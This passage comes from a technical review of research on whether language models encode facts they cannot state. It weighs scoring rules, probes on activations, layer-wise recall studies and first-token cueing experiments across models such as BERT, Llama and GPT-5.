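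The BERT results suggest that real models fall between these extremes. Elazar and colleagues used eight or nine wordings per type of fact on average. If BERT-large had had a 48.1 percent chance of being right on each wording, independent of the others, it would have been right at least once for more than 99 percent of the facts and every time for almost none. It was actually right at least once for 65.7 percent and every time for 29.5 percent. The counting rule still made a large difference, but much less than independence would predict.

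The results for each direction give a better idea of how much of the gap is real. GPT-5 passed all four questions for about 65 percent of the facts it had encoded, a shortfall of 35 percentage points. On the direct questions alone, which follow the direction in which the article presents the fact, the shortfall was 17 points, or about half as large. Most of the rest comes from facts that GPT-5 could give in one direction but not the other. Whether that counts as failing to know the fact depends on how one defines "know".

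The 17 points may still overstate the problem, because a fact has to pass both direct questions but only one of the two questions asked with the passage. The fairest comparison within WikiProfile would be between the formal direct question and the nearly identical question that follows the passage, because the passage is the main difference between them.

Some of the failures may also come from faulty questions, since one bad question out of four is enough to make a fact count as unknown. Calderon and colleagues examined 237 facts for which four frontier models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43 of them. They then checked 50 facts that three of the four models had got wrong and found three more errors, too few to explain most of the shortfall.

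The high encoding rate does not depend on the lenient pass threshold. When Calderon and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99, so that one wrong answer out of eight meant failure, the frontier models still counted as encoding nearly all the facts.

*When a Model Gets a Fact Wrong* argues that the pattern of the gap is better evidence than its size. If the scoring alone had caused the gap, the commentary reasons, the difference between rare and popular facts would have been similar on both tests. But this does not follow. Suppose a model has a 96 percent chance of passing any question about a popular fact and an 89 percent chance for a rare one, again independently:

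| | Popular facts | Rare facts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes one question | 96% | 89% | 7 points |
| Passes either of two | 99.8% | 98.8% | 1 point |
| Passes all four | 85% | 63% | 22 points |

A 7-point difference mostly disappears under the loose test and triples under the strict one. The last row almost exactly matches Gemini 3 Pro's scores. Real results are not independent, so the scoring probably distorts them less than this, but the comparison between rare and popular facts needs the same caution as the overall gap. Success rates on a single question would be more informative.

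### Whether the passage gives the answer away

The passage could also raise the encoding rate by giving away the answer. A typical passage has about 100 words. The one about Love and Money says that the band was Scottish and started in Glasgow in 1985, and it names the other three founders. None of this reveals the name Bobby Paterson, but similar details in other passages might give away the answer when it is a place or an occupation.

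Calderon and colleagues instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose answers that a reader could not guess from the preceding text. For example, the instructions rule out "South Africa" as the answer in a passage about the airline Airlink, because the passage has just placed the company in Johannesburg. Further checks removed nearly two-thirds of the candidates. When the questions came with the passage, the models had to answer without thinking, which made it harder for them to work out an answer from other facts.

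These precautions are imperfect. The instructions call "tennis player" an excellent choice in a passage that describes Liam Broady as a British professional, but a model could guess "tennis player" without having heard of him.

However, Gemma 3 1B had the same passages and passed the test on only 14 percent of the facts, so the answers can't have been obvious from the text. A larger model could guess better because it knows more about the world. But even if GPT-5 could correctly guess half of the facts it had not learned, it would still need to have stored about 90 percent of all the facts to reach its score of 95 percent. For guessing to explain the whole gap between what it encoded and what it recalled directly, it would have to correctly guess almost nine out of ten of the facts it had not learned.

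Researchers could also estimate directly how often the passage alone is enough, by running the same test on facts that a model cannot have learned, such as events from after its training ended. Tulving and Pearlstone similarly used published word norms to estimate how often their students could have guessed.

### Why wording seemed not to matter

Calderon and colleagues report that wording did not affect their results. They compared formal and conversational versions of four kinds of question for each of the 13 models, with and without thinking, and none of the 104 comparisons showed a significant difference.

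This doesn't necessarily contradict the work on BERT, because the tests measured different things. Calderon and colleagues compared how often a model passed with each wording, while Elazar and colleagues compared the answers fact by fact. A model could pass the formal question for the first 80 of 100 facts and the conversational question for the last 80. Its success rate would be 80 percent for both wordings, so comparing the rates would show no difference. Yet it would pass both questions for only 60 facts, and for the other 40 the result would depend on the wording.

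Calderon and colleagues have good evidence that neither wording was much harder overall, but a model may still have passed one version of a particular question and failed the other. They would count this as a failure to know the fact, because they require a model to pass both versions.

Frontier models may be less sensitive to wording than BERT was. The BERT models had at most 340 million parameters and were not specifically trained to answer questions, and some of the test sentences were awkward. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, BERT-base identified religions 60 percentage points more often from "who converted to" than from "is affiliated with the … religion". Calderon and colleagues had already refined WikiProfile's questions to remove ambiguity, and chat models have been trained extensively on questions like these. Two clear wordings may not differ enough to reveal this sensitivity.

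### When a likely token is only a good guess

In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for stored facts among the tokens to which a model assigns a high probability but does not output. For example, a model asked for the capital of Washington state may answer "Seattle" while also assigning "Olympia" a high probability. Their measure, Hits@k, is the share of questions for which the correct answer is among the k most probable tokens.

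They tested nine models on facts about general subjects, films and books, and told the models to say "unsure" if they did not know. The general facts came from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. For the most popular tenth of its subjects, Llama 3 8B answered 9.8 percent of the questions correctly. A match for the correct answer was among its top five tokens for 48.3 percent of them and among its top 100 for 90.5 percent. (Tao and colleagues also give a top-five figure of 57.9 percent for this model, but that is higher than any of their detailed results for popular, less popular and rare subjects.)

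Some of these matches are probably accidental. A token counts as a match if it shares three consecutive characters with the correct answer, so "the" and "and" would both match "Netherlands". Checking more tokens makes accidental matches more likely.

Even a complete match may be only a good guess. Petroni and colleagues found the correct answer among BERT's top ten words about 60 percent of the time, and among its top 100 about 80 percent. One of their examples was the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, who was born in Florence. BERT's top five answers were Rome, Florence, Naples, Milan and Bologna, and the first three had nearly equal probabilities. BERT could have produced this list just from the Italian sound of Conti's name. Similarly, a model might rank Olympia highly only because it is a city in Washington.

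One way to tell the difference is to ask the same question about someone else. If BERT had ranked Florence much higher for Conti than for other people with Italian names, that would have suggested it had learned something about Conti in particular. Berglund and colleagues used similar reasoning when they compared correct names with random ones. Hits@k doesn't include this kind of comparison.

Tao and colleagues argue that Hits@k measures real knowledge. They point out that the gap between Hits@k and accuracy appears across subjects, and that the two measures rank the models differently. But plausible guesses could produce both patterns. Some of the rankings are also hard to explain if Hits@k reflects stored facts. On popular books, Llama 3 8B scored 67.8 percent when the top 100 tokens were counted, while the much larger Llama 3 70B scored 44.2 percent.

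Another experiment by Tao and colleagues is more informative because it required complete answers. When a model was about to say "unsure", they removed that token and other uninformative ones, picked the most probable remaining token, and let the model continue. On the popular DBpedia subjects, this raised accuracy from 9.8 to 13.6 percent for Llama 3 8B and from 11.2 to 23.0 percent for Llama 3 70B, the largest gain of any model. So both models, especially the larger one, sometimes said "unsure" when they could have answered correctly.

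These gains are still far smaller than one might expect from the Hits@5 scores of 48.3 and 57.8 percent. The method tries only one token per question, so it would miss a correct answer that the model ranked third or fourth. Those answers could be facts that the model has stored but ranks too low, or tokens that it would have ranked just as highly for a different subject.

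## Reading knowledge from a model's internal states

Researchers could not tell from a list of BERT's likely words whether it had learned where Conti was born or had only predicted it from the sound of his name. With open models, they can also examine the activations that lead to those words. If the activations separate right answers from wrong ones better than the model's choices do, the model may have stored more than it can produce.

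The usual tool is a probe. To build one that tells right answers from wrong ones, researchers collect many questions, pair each with a right and a wrong answer, and feed each pair to the model. At one layer and one token they record the activations, typically a list of several thousand numbers, and label the list "correct" or "incorrect". They then fit a formula to the labelled lists:

P(correct) = σ(w · h + b)

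Here h is the list of activations, w is a list with one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. The function σ turns the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b but leaves the language model unchanged. The researchers then test the probe on new questions.

Many studies score probes by AUC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

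A high AUC shows that a weighted sum of the activations can detect something correlated with correct answers, but that may not be the fact itself. Models answer questions about famous people more accurately, so a probe that detected only fame would beat chance. The model may also not use what the probe finds. A low AUC is inconclusive too, because the activations may contain the information in a form that a weighted sum misses.

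### Early searches for a truth signal

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained probes without telling them which answers were right. They turned each yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into two statements, one for each answer. Only one can be true, so the probabilities that a probe gives them, p⁺ and p⁻, should add up to 1. The probe's training made this quantity as small as possible:

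[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes pairs of probabilities that do not add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from answering 0.5 every time. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probes were right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers. Probes trained on the correct labels reached 83.7 percent.

Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions in front of the real one, expecting models to imitate the errors. Most models were robust to this, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. The probe on the same model scored 82.1 percent without the wrong answers and 83.8 percent with them. So a model's output can get worse while its activations remain just as informative. The result has less to do with stored facts, because most of the datasets asked about a text in the prompt, such as whether a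 review was positive.

Properties other than truth also satisfy the two rules in the formula. For example, a statement and its opposite cannot both be what most people believe. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the method removes the most prominent difference between the two statements, which is the wording of yes and no, and then treats the next most prominent difference as knowledge, though it may be something else.

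*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) changes a model's activations as well as reading them. The method uses labelled questions and answers to find a direction in the activations associated with true statements, then shifts the activations in that direction while the model writes its answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) note in *Inside-Out* that this kind of steering can make a model answer correctly where it had failed. The method applies the same shift to every question, so it cannot reveal any particular answer, but it could make the model more cautious in general, as a warning in the prompt might.

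### Ranking answers from the inside

Gekhman and colleagues measured what a model stores and what it expresses on the same scale. For each question, they scored a set of right and wrong answers and paired every right answer with every wrong one. The model's knowledge of the question, K, is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher.

Suppose the question is who designed the Velmar clock tower, and the set has two correct answers and three incorrect ones. Pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one gives 2 × 3 = 6 pairs.

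| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomas Veit | No | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Ilse Marrant | Yes | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Ada Korsen | No | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Marrant | Yes | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Jonas Rehl | No | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The model gives "Ilse Marrant" a higher probability than Korsen and Rehl, and "Marrant" a higher probability than only Rehl, so K = 3/6 = 0.5. A probe on the model's activations scores both correct answers above all three wrong ones, so K = 6/6 = 1. The model would most often name Tomas Veit, even though the probe ranks the right architect first.

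The probability of generating an answer is an external score, because it uses only the model's output. Gekhman and colleagues tried two other external scores, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to judge it. An internal score can use the model's activations, and theirs came from a linear probe. They say a model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a significantly higher average K than the best external score.

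They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions based on Wikidata. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a book's author, a product's manufacturer or a musician's record label, all of which are hard to guess. For each question they drew 1,000 answers from each model and added the true one if it was missing. Another model, Qwen2.5 14B, judged which answers were right.

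The probe beat every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, K was 40 percent higher with the probe than with the best external score, in relative terms (as in a rise from 0.50 to 0.70). The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama. The best external score was always the model's judgment of a proposed answer, which means the models could recognize some answers they were unlikely to generate.

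One question asked which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76 percent and "Volvo" about 1 percent. But the probe ranked both "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above all four wrong answers.

Comparing answers to the same question controls for the subject's fame, which is the same whichever answer the probe is scoring. Gekhman and colleagues also trained the probe only on questions that the model had answered correctly. Otherwise, they reasoned, it might learn to detect whether the model could answer a question rather than which answer was right. For the marriage questions, they ensured that nobody named in a training question was the answer to a test question, so the probe could not learn test answers during training.

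The hidden knowledge was hard to use. The model's greedy answers had an average accuracy of 21.2 percent. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7 percent, while choosing the sampled answer with the highest probability raised it to 22.3 percent.

### Right answers that never appeared

One reason for the small gain is that the probe can choose only among answers the model has produced. For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. For 9 percent of all questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it. That figure falls to 7.2 percent when the count includes only questions where the model produced no correct answer in any form and assigned the true answer a probability below 1 percent. If the true answers had been added by hand, the probe's choices would have been right 32.0 percent of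 the time.

The probe is unlikely to have picked the true answer by luck when it had to rank that answer above many different wrong ones. The model almost never gave these true answers itself, so the probe had not simply learned to prefer answers the model was likely to give.

The probe may also have partly learned to prefer names in the style of a database entry. Its correct training examples were answers that exactly matched the entry in the database, while its incorrect ones came from sampling at a high temperature, which can produce odd phrases such as "BMW engines". The true answers that Gekhman and colleagues added by hand came from the same database, so a probe with this preference would favour them. Adding wrong answers in that style, such as the record label of a different musician, would show how much this matters.

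### Where the signal lies

How well a probe works depends heavily on which token's activations it reads. Earlier probes often used the last token of the response, but a chat model may answer in a full sentence, such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found that the signal peaks at the exact answer, here "Hartford". On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, probes on Mistral 7B had an AUC of 0.71 at the last token and 0.85 at the exact answer. The best measure based on output probabilities reached 0.75.

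A probe on the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, already reached 0.76. Orgad and colleagues think these activations reflect the model's general ability to answer the question. If so, much of a probe's success at spotting errors comes from telling hard questions from easy ones, a confound that Gekhman and colleagues later tried to avoid.

Orgad and colleagues then trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most did better than chance, even on quite different tasks, but they rarely beat a simple score based on the model's output probabilities. The transfer therefore did not require a single internal representation of truth for every kind of task, which Burns and colleagues had suggested models might have. The probes beat the score mostly when the training and test tasks were similar, such as two sets of factual questions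 or two tests of common sense.

Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have separate signals for different skills. A probe trained on trivia therefore does not reliably show whether a model has encoded an unstated precondition, such as the one in the car wash example.

They also had a probe choose among 30 sampled answers to each question. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions, including some where the model usually gave a wrong answer but occasionally the right one. A probe can therefore help when a right answer is among the samples, but these results don't measure how often that happens. It may have happened less often in Gekhman and colleagues' harder test, which could explain why the overall gain there was so much smaller.

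### Committing to the wrong first token

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, studied the step where a model picks the first token of its answer. They mainly used the output probabilities at that step, and added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin a correct answer. In one example, the correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave 24 percent to "Saint" and smaller shares to "St" and another acceptable opening, about 50 percent in all. But greedy decoding chose "Mos", which begins a wrong answer, because its 31 percent was more than any single correct opening had.

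Yeom and colleagues call a wrong answer a commitment failure if the correct openings had a combined probability of at least 20 percent. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, all instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow requests. Between 16 and 47 percent of the wrong answers were commitment failures, and the share rose with model size in both families. They conclude that larger models know more but also fail more often to use what they know.

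The figures do not fully support that conclusion. In about 80 percent of these failures, the model began with a correct token but then gave a wrong answer, such as "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" is very weak evidence that the model had learned the answer was Smith. The scoring may add to the problem, because a response counted as correct only if it contained an accepted name. A right answer in an unlisted form would be marked wrong, and it would probably begin with a correct token.

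In the remaining errors, the model favored a wrong opening even though correct ones had at least 20 percent probability. These errors made up 2.9 percent of all wrong answers for the smallest Qwen model and 10.2 percent for Llama 3.1 70B. Some may still be plausible guesses, such as Florence for Conti.

Comparing models with and without instruction tuning is more informative. When tuned Qwen models preferred a wrong opening token in this way, they gave it an average probability of 31 percent at the smallest size and 57 percent at the largest. Without the tuning, the average stayed near 30 percent at every size. Yeom and colleagues argue that instruction tuning makes larger models put more probability on a single answer, whether it is right or wrong. When that answer is wrong, repeated sampling is less likely to produce the right one.

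### How a fact travels through the layers

Probes and lists of probabilities don't show what the model does with the information. Researchers investigate this by changing part of the computation and checking whether the answer changes.

Most current language models are transformers, and each of their layers has two main parts. Attention brings information from earlier tokens to later ones. The other part, called an MLP, works on each token separately, and earlier research suggests that it stores many of the facts. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They describe three steps:

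1. In the early layers, the MLPs add information about the subject at its last token, "Music".
2. Attention brings information about the relation, "is owned by", to the last token of the sentence.
3. In later layers, attention at that last token picks out the matching detail, "Apple".

In the first step, the model adds far more information about the subject than it needs to complete the sentence. When Geva and colleagues converted the activations for a subject into words, close to half of the 50 highest-scoring words were related to the subject. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". A probe could therefore find a detail at the subject's token whether or not the question was about that detail.

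To test the later steps, Geva and colleagues blocked the last token from receiving information from other tokens in a few layers at a time. Blocking information from the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking information from the rest of the sentence reduced it by 35 to 45 percent, and the critical layers were earlier. So the models depended on both routes. But the study tested each model only on sentences it had completed correctly, so the results explain successful recall and merely suggest where recall could fail.

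### Sending a result back to earlier layers

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied failures on questions that combine two facts. One question asks for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", so the model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. They selected questions for which a model could give both facts separately but not the combined answer, so the failures were not due to missing facts.

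The researchers tested six models from the Llama and Pythia families. To read an activation, they inserted it into a separate prompt that led the model to describe what it represented. Activations at the last token of "Imagine" produced the intermediate answer, such as Lennon, in 41 to 78 percent of cases, mostly in the early layers. The final answer appeared in later layers, at the last token of the question. When the model answered wrongly, the intermediate answer generally appeared in later layers than when it answered correctly. By then, the computation may have passed the layers that could supply the second fact.

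Biran and colleagues tested this by copying an activation from a later layer back into an earlier one, at the same token of the same question, so that the layers in between processed it a second time. This corrected 32 to 66 percent of the failures, depending on the model and the token. The activation came from the model's own failed attempt, so copying it added no outside information about the answer.

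However, a failure counted as corrected if any choice of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has 496 ways to copy from a later layer into an earlier one. Like pass@k, the result shows only that the answer is reachable. Some successes may also occur because one of many disturbances to the computation happened to produce the right name. Testing an equal number of random changes would show how often this happens.

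Other evidence suggests that the order of the layers matters. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tested writing new facts into particular layers of a model. Facts needed for the first step of a multi-hop question worked best in early layers, and facts needed for the second step worked best in late ones. Writing the same fact into several layers worked better than writing it into just one.

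This order can reverse on longer questions. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) read activations from GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four steps. On four-step questions, they could read Llama's final answer from around layer 4 on average, but the first intermediate answer only from between layers 5 and 6. They saw no reversal on two-step questions, where Biran and colleagues' account may still hold. They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and later layers select among them. The final answer might also appear early because it is strongly associated with the words of the question, which could let the model skip the intermediate steps.

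Liu and colleagues' counts also show how often Llama failed to combine facts it could recall. Of the two-step questions for which it could answer every step separately, it got 41 percent wrong. For questions with three or four steps, the figure was 59 percent.

### What a probe may be reading instead

The main objection to probes is that they may detect something that accompanies right answers, rather than the stored fact itself. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, true or not. A model that associates Barack Obama with Chicago may complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", which they count as correct. It may also complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", which is wrong. The same association produces both answers,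 so the activations may look alike.

They sorted the errors of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B by blocking attention to the subject, as Geva and colleagues had done. If blocking changed the output more than it did for the average correct answer, they attributed the error to an association with the subject. For Llama, standard error-detection methods had AUCs of 0.48 to 0.69 on the errors attributed to associations, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 on the other errors. Associations accounted for 16 percent of Llama's errors and about 29 percent of its errors on the most popular subjects.

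Comparing answers to the same question does not fully remove this problem. A probe that detected only how strongly an answer is associated with the subject would often rank a book's true author first, because authors and their books are frequently mentioned together. The model would then have stored a link between the author and the book, but not necessarily the fact that the author wrote it. A better test would use wrong answers that are linked to the book equally strongly, such as its translator or main character.

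*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) describes two kinds of internal signals of truthfulness. One kind depends on information passing from the question to the answer, and the other comes from the answer alone. The first mattered more for popular subjects and the second for rare ones. The finding for rare subjects is a problem for claims about hidden knowledge, because rare facts are the ones models most often fail to produce.

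Another control is to have a different model predict the errors. Models tend to fail on the same questions, so an outside model can do well just by detecting which questions are hard. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) reports that on factual questions where models differed in whether they were right, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5 percent over an outside model's. The activations seem to contain some information about what that model knows, but much less than a probe's accuracy alone would suggest.

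Ruscio and Thompson (2026) combined several controls in *On the Tip of the Tongue: Why LLMs Hallucinate Answers They Can Decode*, which shares only its main title with the paper by Sok and colleagues. They looked for the first token of the right answer in the middle layers and required it to score higher than up to eight answers to other questions of the same kind, such as other people's birthplaces for a birthplace question. They read the activations in three ways, one of which used a trained probe. To check that the probe's success came from the model rather than the probe itself, they compared it with an identical probe trained on random labels. All three methods found the right token in a substantial share of the cases where the model chose a different one.

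Ruscio and Thompson then strengthened the right token's signal in the final layer to a level typical of the model's successes. Most models then chose the right token in the majority of cases they had previously failed. But the edit requires knowing the answer, and a similar boost could presumably make a model choose many wrong tokens too. Even with the right first token, most of the full answers were wrong.

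Ruscio and Thompson ran a different experiment that supplied no answer from outside the model. They looked for facts that a model gave under one prompt format but not another, with the question unchanged. They copied activations from the successful run into the failing one, and this increased support for the right answer. As a control, they used activations from runs about other facts. The copied activations may only have carried over an answer that the successful run had already worked out. But the model could recall the answer without a probe, since changing the format was enough to produce it.

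### Hidden knowledge or the wrong question

This fits an alternative reading by Calderon and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *Inside-Out*. They suggest that when a fact seems accessible only through a model's internals, the model may have encoded it but recall it only in some contexts. The model might then state the fact if given the right prompt.

The 1,000 samples do not rule out the possibility that a different cue would have helped. Gekhman and colleagues asked each question in one wording with one instruction, so drawing more answers gave the model more chances with the same cue. They say that a more carefully written instruction might have worked much better. The models' judgements of proposed answers also suggest that a cue could help, because showing a model the answer and asking about it revealed knowledge that generation did not.

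On either reading, the model has stored the fact, but the readings differ on whether some prompt could bring it out. Running both tests on the same facts would help settle this. If a model failed to name the manufacturer of a bus in 1,000 attempts, but named it after reading the start of the bus's Wikipedia article, it would have needed a better cue. If it still failed with the article, the probe might have found knowledge that is very hard to reach, or ranked the right name first for some other reason.

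## Supplying part of the answer or a related fact

Sok and colleagues tested a much shorter cue than the start of a Wikipedia article. They started the model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue from there, a method they call first-token cueing. For the question about the Velmar clock tower, the reply would start with "Ilse".

They tested the cue on 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The English questions came from TriviaQA and from two sets of real Google queries, NQ-Open and WebQuestions. A fourth dataset, MKQA, supplied questions in seven languages. The main results exclude questions with one-token answers, about a tenth of the English ones, because the cue would give away the whole answer.

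The table shows the smallest and largest model of each family on the English questions.

| Model | Accuracy without the cue | Errors the cue corrected | Correct answers the cue broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6.2% | 21.6% | 37.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.7% | 44.6% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.4% | 44.2% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.0% | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 15.0% | 31.9% | 19.3% |
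| Qwen2.5 72B | 67.7% | 44.5% | 4.8% |

The cue corrected between 40 and 50 percent of the errors in 13 of the 16 models, and the other three had the lowest accuracy. Llama 3.2 1B made more than two and a half times as many errors as Llama 3.1 70B, but the cue corrected a similar share of each model's errors. The cue also made some correct answers wrong. It always came from the dataset's main form of the answer, so a model that was about to give an accepted alternative had to start differently and sometimes gave a wrong answer instead.

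Most of the benefit came from the first token of the answer, which for Llama 3.1 8B corrected more errors than all longer openings combined. The cue worked best when the model had already ranked the right token highly. Averaged over the 16 models, it corrected 66 percent of errors where the right token had been the second to fifth choice, and 30 percent where that token had ranked below the top thousand.

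Some errors remained even when the model received the entire answer, and in the largest model of each family 15 to 19 percent of them did. A model can keep writing past the end of the answer, as Llama 3.1 8B did when it extended "Cow" to "Cowpox". Grading mistakes also contributed. One of the researchers checked 200 grades given by the model that scored the answers and found 14 mistakes, 13 of which were correct answers marked wrong.

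### What the first token gives away

The cue contains part of the answer, so some of the corrections may be good guesses. In the question about the 1900 Olympics, a model could guess "Paris" from "P", and hardly any other city would fit "Par". With Llama's tokenizer, the first tokens of the English answers average about three characters, and only a quarter are a single character.

The results suggest that this information matters. In Qwen2.5 72B, the cue raised accuracy by 8.1 percentage points when it was a single character and by 16.6 when it had four or more characters. Gains were smaller in Russian, where the first token is often one letter, than in English or Spanish, but every model improved in every language, so even a small piece of the answer helped.

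In controls run by Sok and colleagues, starting the reply with a random token lowered accuracy in all 16 models, by 22.7 points on average. A neutral opening, "Given the question, my answer is:", changed the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by less than a point. So the gain does not come just from starting the reply for the model.

The third control gave the model a wrong but likely first token. This lowered the accuracy of two Llama models by 7 to 15 points on questions where the correct token raised it by 9 to 23. Sok and colleagues conclude that narrowing the options does not help by itself, but the control can't really show this, because the wrong token was the most probable one apart from the correct token. When the model was about to make an error, it would usually have chosen that token anyway, so the cue changed nothing. When it was about to answer correctly, the cue steered it toward a wrong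 answer. Accuracy would therefore have fallen whatever the reason correct first tokens help.

Another check compared first tokens by how many answers in the dataset begin with them. The cue's advantage over the model's own best candidates was about 8 points for tokens that begin only one answer, 10 to 16 points for tokens shared by 2 to 20 answers, and almost zero for tokens shared by more than 20. If the cue worked by giving the answer away, tokens that begin only one answer should have helped most, so this result counts against the simplest version of the leakage explanation. But a token that is common in the dataset may still give away the answer to a particular question. For example, "Alex" begins many people's names, but in a question about a large Egyptian city it points to Alexandria.

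### Starts the model had considered

A cue gives away less of the answer if the right start was already among the model's likely outputs. To measure how often it was, Sok and colleagues listed the model's most probable first tokens until these together covered 95 percent of the probability. They had the model complete each one and counted a success if any completion was correct. For about two-fifths of the errors, the right start was on this list.

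| Errors corrected | Llama 3.1 8B: cue | Llama 3.1 8B: any candidate | Llama 3.1 70B: cue | Llama 3.1 70B: any candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right start on the list | 54.0% | 63.0% | 49.6% | 57.9% |
| Right start not on the list | 40.4% | 24.8% | 44.6% | 22.6% |

In the first row, the cue picked out something the model had proposed itself. Leakage is therefore less of a worry but still possible, since BERT also had Florence on its list for Conti and may have been guessing. In the second row, the cue supplied a start that the model was very unlikely to produce. This corrected more than two-fifths of the errors, well above what any choice among the model's own candidates could have achieved. However, these cues give the model the most information, so guessing could explain the most here.

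To get independent evidence that the model had stored the facts, Sok and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question without a cue, letting the model reason before each answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, at least one of the 16 was correct for 59 percent of the questions it had originally got wrong, and for 77 percent of those that the cue corrected. The figures for the 70B model were 47 and 62 percent. So the cue and repeated sampling with reasoning tend to succeed on the same questions.

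The questions a model gets right within sixteen attempts and those it gets right when given the answer's first letter would also overlap if the model were guessing. Either kind of help makes it easy to guess an answer that must be one of a dozen countries, but an obscure person's name remains hard to guess. Comparing the overlap among questions with a similar number of plausible answers would separate the two explanations.

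### The crossed-cue test

The best control addresses leakage directly. Suppose one question asks which city hosted the 1900 Olympics (Paris) and another asks which city hosted the 1948 Olympics (London). Each question is run with "P" as the start of the reply and, separately, with "L". Both letters narrow the options to a few cities, so a model that uses them only to narrow its guess should respond to them alike. A model that has stored something about the 1900 Olympics should respond differently to "P" on that question.

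Sok and colleagues built such pairs from the hard cases, where the correct start was not among the model's candidates. The two answers had to be of the same type, such as a person, a place or a date, and neither start could begin a correct answer to the other question. They also matched the starts by the probability the model had given them, which differed by at most a factor of 2.7 in the pairs behind the main result. Because every token is the right start for one question and the wrong start for another, a token that is always easy to continue cannot bias the comparison.

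The model usually abandoned its original answer when given either start. Llama 3.1 8B did so on 74 percent of questions with the correct start and 78 percent with the wrong one. A changed answer therefore doesn't show that the model recognized the cue.

The difference lay in how confidently it continued. Sok and colleagues measured confidence by the entropy of the model's predictions, which is low when the model puts most of the probability on a few tokens. The results for the four models were:

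| Model | Questions | Correct start continued more confidently | Exact answer without a cue | Exact answer with the correct start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,332 | 66.7% | 15.3% | 30.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,485 | 65.0% | 26.9% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2,845 | 64.2% | 11.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1,760 | 60.0% | 14.7% | 34.2% |

Chance would be 50 percent, and with this many questions luck cannot explain the difference. How much recognition it implies depends on the assumptions. Suppose a model recognizes the correct start on a share r of the questions, always continues it more confidently there, and is as likely to favour one start as the other on the rest. Then:

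Preference for the correct start = r + (1 − r)/2

A preference of 60 percent gives r = 20 percent, and 66.7 percent gives r = 33 percent. By this rough calculation, the four models recognized the correct start in between a fifth and a third of the hard cases. The true share could be higher if recognition raises confidence only slightly, because other differences between the continuations would then often outweigh the increase.

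It could also be lower, because the start of an answer may suit a question even if the model does not know the answer. If a question is about an Italian composer, a model may continue "Gio" more smoothly than "Kar" because "Gio" begins Italian names. Matching the starts by probability should remove part of this effect. Most of the preference also remained for Llama 3.1 8B when the answer types were finer, for example separating cities from countries. It fell from 72.2 to 68.8 percent on a measure that combines the two questions in each pair. But the finer types probably do not separate Italian composers from German ones. Pairing each answer with another that fits every detail in the question would be a stricter test.

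The crossed-cue test is good evidence that giving the model the correct start of an answer does more than narrow the answer to a type. It is weaker evidence that the model has stored the particular fact, and it cannot show which of the corrected errors were failures of recall. With the correct start, the models gave the exact answer to only about a third of these questions.

### Why the model rarely finds the start by itself

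If models continue correct starts more confidently, they might be able to try many starts and keep the best. Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B try many starts without access to the answer. For each letter of the alphabet and each digit, they took the most probable token that began with it and let the model complete the reply. This gave 36 candidate answers per question, and at least one was correct for 64.2 percent of the questions. The model's ordinary answers, scored by the same exact-match rule, were correct for 50.0 percent.

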